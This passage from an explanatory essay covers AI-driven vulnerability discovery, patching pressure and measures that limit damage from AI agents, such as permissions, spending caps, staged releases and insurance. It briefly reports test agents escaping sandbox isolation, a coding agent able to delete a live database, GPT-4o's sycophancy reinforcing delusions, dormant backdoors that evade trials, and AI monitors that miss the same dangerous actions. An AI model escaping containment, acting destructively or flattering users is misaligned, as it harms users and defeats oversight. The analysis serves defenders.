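These schemes mostly pay for the kinds of flaw that the company already worries about, so a researcher who finds something unexpected may get neither money nor protection. The agreement to share flaws through the Frontier Model Forum covers part of what the proposed central body would do, but the sharing is private.

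Rewards also attract worthless reports, which AI has made very easy to write. For this reason, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

### When AI does the searching

On 17 November Calif published a flaw in Java, which runs much of the software in banking, aviation and telecommunications. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers, working with AI, found the flaw in an hour and had a working exploit two hours later, spending less than $200 on the AI.

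That price covers one successful search by a specialist. It excludes failed searches, salaries and the cost of developing the methods Calif already had. Calif also sells security services and benefits from an impressive story. Even so, a flaw this serious might once have taken an expert weeks or months to find and exploit.

Oracle, the main company behind Java, released a fix on the day Calif published. According to *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026), the flaw affects only certain processors, and an attacker has to tailor the exploit to each product. Nobody had reported a real attack by that evening. Calif withheld its product-specific exploits to give users time to update.

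The Java flaw was one of more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities published in 2026 by mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a rival to VulnCheck's count stood at 97,664 on 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 in the first eight months of 2026. If these last two counts for 2026 are comparable, the pace rose from about 7,200 a month through August to about 16,000 a month between September and mid-November.

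Part of the growth since earlier years comes from a rule change that lets more organisations give flaws official numbers. VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with finding 442 of the year's flaws by 9 November, or about 0.5%, so that company alone does not account for the surge.

*Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (Wilson, 2026) argues that bug counts are a poor guide to risk because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. VulnCheck says attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws, and that this share has held steady. Even at a steady share, an increase from 48,150 published flaws to 100,000 would raise the number attackers use from about 670 to 1,400.

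### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Anthropic gave Microsoft early access to its Mythos model, which found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April alone. A manager told engineers that the model was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them, according to a ProPublica investigation republished on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, now issues regular updates every two weeks because AI is finding so many bugs.

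Small projects have fewer people to handle reports. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and closed 106 other reports that were duplicates, didn't describe a real vulnerability or couldn't be reproduced (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). The team uses AI to sort and check reports, but a person makes every decision, and the team still has a backlog.

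The backlog includes flaws in the software that gives AI agents their tools. Many agents connect to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 and later handed to an independent foundation. The security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP, including one in Amazon's software that let researchers bypass some security checks in a test account. Most of the flaws came from how developers had used MCP rather than from the standard itself.

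Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that makers have fixed all five flaws that Alt Security has made public, but that many of those it reported privately remain unrepaired. The five fixes are weak evidence that makers repair flaws quickly, because researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Alt Security found the flaws partly with its own AI testing tool, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

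### Which side gains, and when?

AI tools can give defenders an advantage while a flaw is still unknown. A software maker can search its code for flaws before release, and some makers have access to stronger models than the public does. PHP's team, for example, uses an OpenAI system reserved for approved defenders.

When a fix is published for software that customers run themselves, attackers can compare the new version with the old one, work out what changed and attack anyone who hasn't updated. OpenEMR is a free medical records program that serves an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of it after publishing many new flaws in the program on 8 November. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were using five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from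 12 internet addresses.

A simple calculation shows how much the attackers' speed matters. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable servers get the patch every ten days. The share still vulnerable after d days is then

(1/2)^(d/10)

If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable servers every 10 days and attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, 12.5% of the servers are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready. If attackers need only one day, about 93% are. To reduce that to 12.5%, owners would have to patch half of the remaining servers every eight hours.

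Attackers have the tools too. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers had been using an AI-powered tool called ARTEX since at least August. Matthews writes that in some of the attacks they stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

So far, though, AI seems to have helped researchers more than attackers. Only about 1% of the flaws found with AI had been exploited by late July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). That figure predates the PHP and Java flaws and excludes undetected attacks.

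### The cost of haste

Patching within hours leaves little time to check that a patch works. Lichtenberg reports that Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, said emergency patches often go into core systems "without the full testing cycle" and that such rapid change itself causes failures.

In mid-November 2026, several important American systems failed within about ten days. Microsoft products stopped working around the world, the FAA halted flights nationwide, and bank systems had faults. An outage also hit a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the largest US spy agency.

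On 17 November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox Business that institutions were patching "because these vulnerabilities have been identified", and he linked the NSA outage to this patching. The vulnerabilities were in PHP, according to *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026).

The next day Clayton told Congress that the recent failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). The FBI's deputy director said none of them showed signs of malicious activity. Officials also mentioned AI's new capabilities, ageing infrastructure and more frequent patching (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). These explanations are too general to establish which change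 broke which system.

Some of the press went further. The headline on Lichtenberg's article blames flawed patches for breaking banks and airlines, but Clayton's testimony does not establish this. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*, lists the outages alongside recent hacks but concedes that nobody has definitely linked them to AI attacks. The officials' account is also provisional, and the officials were responsible for some of the systems that failed.

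Whether a company should install a patch immediately or test it first depends on the expected loss from each choice. Suppose a week of testing would leave a company with a 2% chance of an attack costing $10 million, an expected loss of $200,000. Installing the patch untested carries a 5% chance of an outage. If an outage would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 and the company should patch immediately. At a bank with old and fragile systems, an outage might cost $20 million. The expected loss would then be $1 million, and the bank should test first. In *'What the hell is going on?'*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. The Department of Homeland Security plans to ask companies to give more warning of big patches so that their customers can prepare.

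### What a mathematical proof adds

Developers can avoid some emergency patches through formal verification, which means proving that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, far more than anyone could test one at a time.

Proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 20 person-years to verify and has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, as Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude found bugs in some of the libraries and had to fix them first. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's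 reasoning.

For one library, written for the RISC-V family of processors, the proofs show only that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is useful because the PHP and Java flaws both involved corrupted memory, but a longer input could still cause an error. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, so they don't rule out errors that arise when two parts of a program use the same memory at once.

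A proof also covers only the code that has been verified. The Java flaw was in handwritten instructions that made a function run faster on certain processors, so a proof about the ordinary version of that function would have missed it. People also have to decide which properties to prove, since a program can be free of memory errors and still let a stranger reset someone's password.

That last difficulty is much worse for a model's learned behaviour. A proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, and nobody knows how to write "never help someone plan an attack" as mathematics. Size is another obstacle. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons and a handful of numbers as input. Large language models have billions of weights and can take whole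 books as input.

Developers can, however, verify the ordinary software that carries out a model's requests. A payment program proven to reject any payment over $100 will do so even when an attacker has taken control of the model.

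## What limits the damage when a flaw goes unnoticed?

A fixed limit on payments reduces the damage even when nobody has found the flaw. Other measures do the same by restricting what an agent can reach, how many people a fault affects or how long the harm lasts.

### What an agent can reach

Trout and colleagues describe the rule of two, a guideline that an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, reading private data, and sending information out or making important changes. The exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot needed all three, so removing any one of them would have stopped the theft, even while Microsoft was unaware of the flaw.

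But people buy assistants to combine these abilities. A salesperson has little use for one that can't read customers' emails. A company can split the job between two agents, one that reads outside email and another that reads private files, but the agents still have to share information. If the first can send the second a free-text summary, that summary can include an attacker's instructions.

The rule of two also does little to prevent accidents. Replit's coding agent could delete a live database without reading anything from an attacker, so an agent that follows the rule could do the same. Preventing this requires narrower permissions, such as letting the agent work only on a copy of the database.

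Isolation can fail too, because it relies on software that has its own flaws. OpenAI's test agents escaped through the service that supplied their software, and OpenAI's repairs didn't stop them for long. A second barrier that didn't depend on that service might have contained them, but it would also have made it harder for them to get software they legitimately needed.

### How much one mistake can cost

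Human approval stops some errors before they do harm, but reviewers cost money. In the lending example from Srivastava and Sah, reviewers reduced the expected loss from $1,275 to $225 per application, so each review is worth up to $1,050 to the lender. If each error cost $500 instead of $50,000, a review would be worth only $10.50. This is a reason to save approvals for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

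Another reason is that people get used to clicking "yes". Srivastava and Sah cite research from aviation, medicine and process control on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. They estimate that a five-minute emergency stop and human approval of unusual orders would have cut Knight Capital's expected loss by 83%. They assume that only 15% of failures would have caused harm with those controls in place, so the figure illustrates their method and doesn't measure the effect.

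A spending limit caps losses even when nobody has noticed the flaw. If each of n agents can lose at most K dollars a day, together they can lose at most n × K. For 2,000 agents with a limit of $100,000 each, that is $200 million a day, however heavy the tail of the loss distribution would be without the limit. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies the same bound to AI subscriptions, where a provider that cuts off each customer at a fixed level of use can calculate its largest possible cost.

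The limit has to apply to the total as well as to each payment, or an attacker will make many small payments. The Binance thieves took about $6.3 billion in nearly four hours. A limit of $100 million an hour would have kept the loss to about $400 million, provided the stolen credentials couldn't also raise the limit. But it would also have delayed honest customers' withdrawals, which can start a panic.

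Dollar limits don't reduce the harm from leaked medical records. The equivalent for data is a limit on how many records an agent can open in a day, but this is hard to apply when the agent's job is to analyse all of them.

### How many people a release exposes

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group of users before everyone else. A simple formula shows why this helps:

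harm before detection = users exposed × harm rate × time to notice

Suppose a new version harms one user in 100,000 each day, and the company takes a week to notice. If all 10 million users have the new version, it harms 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 7 = 700 people in that week. If the company first releases it to only 1% of users, it harms seven.

This slightly overstates the benefit of a staged release, because a company with fewer users also gets fewer complaints. Suppose every harmed user complains at once, staff investigate after the fifth complaint, and finding and withdrawing the fault takes another two days. The small release takes five days to produce five complaints, and two more people are harmed during the investigation. The full release produces five complaints in a little over an hour, and 200 more people are harmed during the investigation. The totals are seven and 205, and the whole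 difference arises in the two days after the investigation begins.

If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty 2024 update to 1% of computers first, and had noticed the problem as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Rolling back to an earlier version works best when the harm builds up slowly. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found it sycophantic, according to Trout and colleagues. In some cases the changed model had reinforced people's delusions.

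When a new version repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, staging its release leaves everyone in the later groups vulnerable for longer.

A trial on the first 1% of users helps much less against a dormant flaw. An attacker who has planted a backdoor, or found a flaw and kept it secret, has no reason to use it during the trial. The harm rate is then zero, so the formula also gives zero for any number of users or days. The company sees no harm and releases the system to everyone. When the attacker acts, 10 million users are exposed, as they would have been without the trial.

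Rolling back to an earlier model may not help, because that model may have the same backdoor if the poisoned documents were also in its training data. Releasing a model in stages gives outside researchers more time to look for flaws, and an attacker who waits risks a routine update removing the flaw. A company could also keep a fifth of its customers permanently on a different model. This would limit the number exposed on the day of the attack, but the company would then have two systems to maintain.

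A restricted release can also protect people who don't use the model. Anthropic gave Mozilla and other defenders early access to Mythos. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, using the model, released 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Nobody knows how many attacks the early access prevented.

### Keeping the weights

None of these measures work on a stolen copy of a model, because the developer doesn't control it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, lists 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights and recommends keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them.

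Model weights are large files, so limiting how much data can leave the developer's network slows their theft. A thief who can copy a gigabyte a second needs about 17 minutes to take a one-terabyte model. If the network lets out only 10 gigabytes a day by that route, the theft takes 100 days, and staff have much longer to notice it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such controls. They are inconvenient because the developer has to move weights between its own data centres and researchers need to work with them, and a thief could use any exception made to the limits.

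Some developers publish their models' weights. They can't recall a flawed model after that, but outsiders can inspect it, and a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company.

### Using more than one provider

Suppose a firm relies on one AI provider and has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that destroys all its work. If it divides the work equally between two such providers with independent flaws, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing half rises to 1.98%. The expected loss stays the same, but the split helps a lot if the firm could survive losing half its work and not all of it.

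The second provider can increase the risk to confidential data. If both providers hold the same records, a leak at either one exposes them, which raises the chance of exposure from 1% to 1.99%.

Flaws at different providers aren't fully independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five of the programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, switching providers will become a weaker remedy.

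Trout and colleagues propose adding circuit breakers that slow down or isolate whole groups of agents when they behave strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. These could limit the damage from a fault that several providers share. But they would have to work across companies that currently have no common system for identifying one another's agents, and a false alarm would stop a lot of legitimate work.

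### Why safeguards don't simply multiply

Most companies use several of these measures together. If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, 0.01% of dangerous actions get past both (0.01 × 0.01). Reliability engineers have long distrusted the assumption of independence, because two safety valves from the same factory can have the same defect.

K. N. Fleming proposed a simple correction in 1975, the beta-factor model. A share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all the safeguards at once, and the rest are independent. If each safeguard misses a share p of dangerous actions, the share that both miss is about

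[(1 − β)p]² + βp

If p is 1% and β is 0.1, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.008% + 0.1%, or about 0.11%. This is about 11 times the probability for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Safeguards, each missing 1% | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
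| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.100% |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind after the second achieves almost nothing. Halving the shared causes of failure would lower the figure for two safeguards to about 0.06%. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, recommend keeping safeguards separate and building them in different ways. They also note that the model assumes a shared cause always disables every safeguard, which is too pessimistic if the third safeguard really is different.

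For industrial equipment, engineers often estimate β with a checklist from the safety standard IEC 61508, which gives values between 0.5% and 10%. β can be much higher for AI safeguards. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of nearly a half. When a set of fixed rules was combined with an AI judge, their misses were close to independent.

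Those measurements didn't involve an attacker who adapts. A real attacker would look for the actions that both safeguards miss.

Training methods may share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven general ways such techniques could fail. They tentatively concluded that many would fail under the same conditions. For instance, if safety makes a product slower or less capable, a company in a hurry may skimp on several techniques at once. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't provide a value for β.

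Extra safeguards also block more legitimate actions. If two safeguards each block 2% of legitimate actions and their false alarms are independent, together they block nearly 4%.

### Who pays for what remains?

Insurance can keep a firm in business after a loss and compensate the people the firm harmed. Most insurers now cover AI by accident. Their policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability don't mention AI, so they may cover the losses it causes. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers hadn't priced this risk, and they can't easily tell how much of it a set of policies contains.

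Many insurers are now removing coverage for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Several large insurers filed their own exclusions. In the autumn, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned that exclusions were spreading and that most customers hadn't checked their policies.

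When insurers exclude AI from a policy, the customer bears the loss. A few insurers sell AI-specific policies, with limits of up to $50 million. Insurers often exclude failures of the underlying model, because one failure could produce claims from thousands of customers. That exclusion is hard to apply because, without good logs, it may be impossible to tell whether the model made the mistake or the customer set it up badly, and the dispute then ends up in court.

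Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's total losses vary less relative to their size, but heavy tails weaken this effect. If losses are independent and not too extreme, selling 100 times as many policies cuts this relative variation by a factor of ten, compared with only about 4.6 if losses follow a power law with an α of 1.5. With an α of 0.8, selling more policies no longer helps, because ten times as many policies bring in ten times the premiums but typical total claims grow about 18-fold. Claims grow faster than premiums because a larger set of policies is more likely to include a gigantic loss.

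An insurer can limit its loss on each policy, but the losses still add up if one flaw hits every customer. If 2,000 customers each have $10 million of cover and all claim the full amount at once, the claims total $20 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about that amount as the most that insurers could feasibly cover, in whole or in large part, after an AI disaster. Anthropic has warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

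### Paying for a catastrophe

Among other ways to cover larger losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, through which the leading AI developers would insure each other. American nuclear operators have one, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they also set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Serious nuclear incidents have since declined sharply, though regulators also tightened the rules after the accident. An AI mutual's inspections could be more valuable than its payouts, because it would have very few members and the same flaw might affect all of them. If five companies had to pay $13 billion between them, each would owe $2.6 billion.

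Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, who earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The insurer then uses that money to pay claims. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents the bonds as a way to move risk off insurers' books and pay out quickly. They are expensive because the full amount has to sit in a trust from the start. If investors want an extra $30 million a year for a $500 million bond with a 1% yearly chance of paying out, the insurer pays six times the expected loss. Investors would also know far less about the risk than AI companies do. Such bonds make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

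Only a government has enough money to cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues point to American nuclear power, where insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry shares about the next $13 billion and the government backs the rest. They argue that the state would probably have to step in after an AI catastrophe anyway. If it promised that support in advance, it could charge for the guarantee and require better security in return.

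### Does insurance make companies more careful?

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to limit the damage from an undetected flaw. Suppose a spending limit on an AI agent costs a firm $50,000 a year in delays but cuts its expected losses from $100,000 to $20,000. An uninsured firm gains $30,000 by adopting the limit. A fully insured firm whose premium stays the same loses $50,000, because the insurer keeps the savings. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. If the insurer lowers the premium by $80,000 for firms that adopt the limit, the insured firm also gains $30,000. Having the firm pay part of each loss also gives it a reason to reduce risk.

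Good evidence shows that insurers can encourage prevention. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims to find out what was killing patients, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices got discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. These practices were probably a major cause, but surely not the only one. An AI insurer can check permissions, spending limits and backups and set the premium accordingly, even though it is no better than its customer at seeing a hidden flaw.

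Competition can undermine this, because insurers who are short of customers are tempted to ask fewer questions. Trout and colleagues think cyber insurers could have reduced the surge in ransomware around 2020 by insisting earlier on basic protections such as two-factor authentication. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits.

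A state guarantee creates moral hazard on a larger scale, particularly if it is free. Trout and colleagues note evidence that the US programme for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this effect. The problem remains without a guarantee, because companies may expect a rescue anyway. A company with $20 billion in assets also can't lose more than that, even if it causes $100 billion of damage.

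Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward customers who meet good safety standards for agents, and the lead author's employer maintains one of the four standards they compare. They disclose this commercial conflict of interest, and their historical cases don't depend on the company's data. But their forecast that AI insurance cover could reach billions of dollars per customer by 2030 concerns the company's own market.
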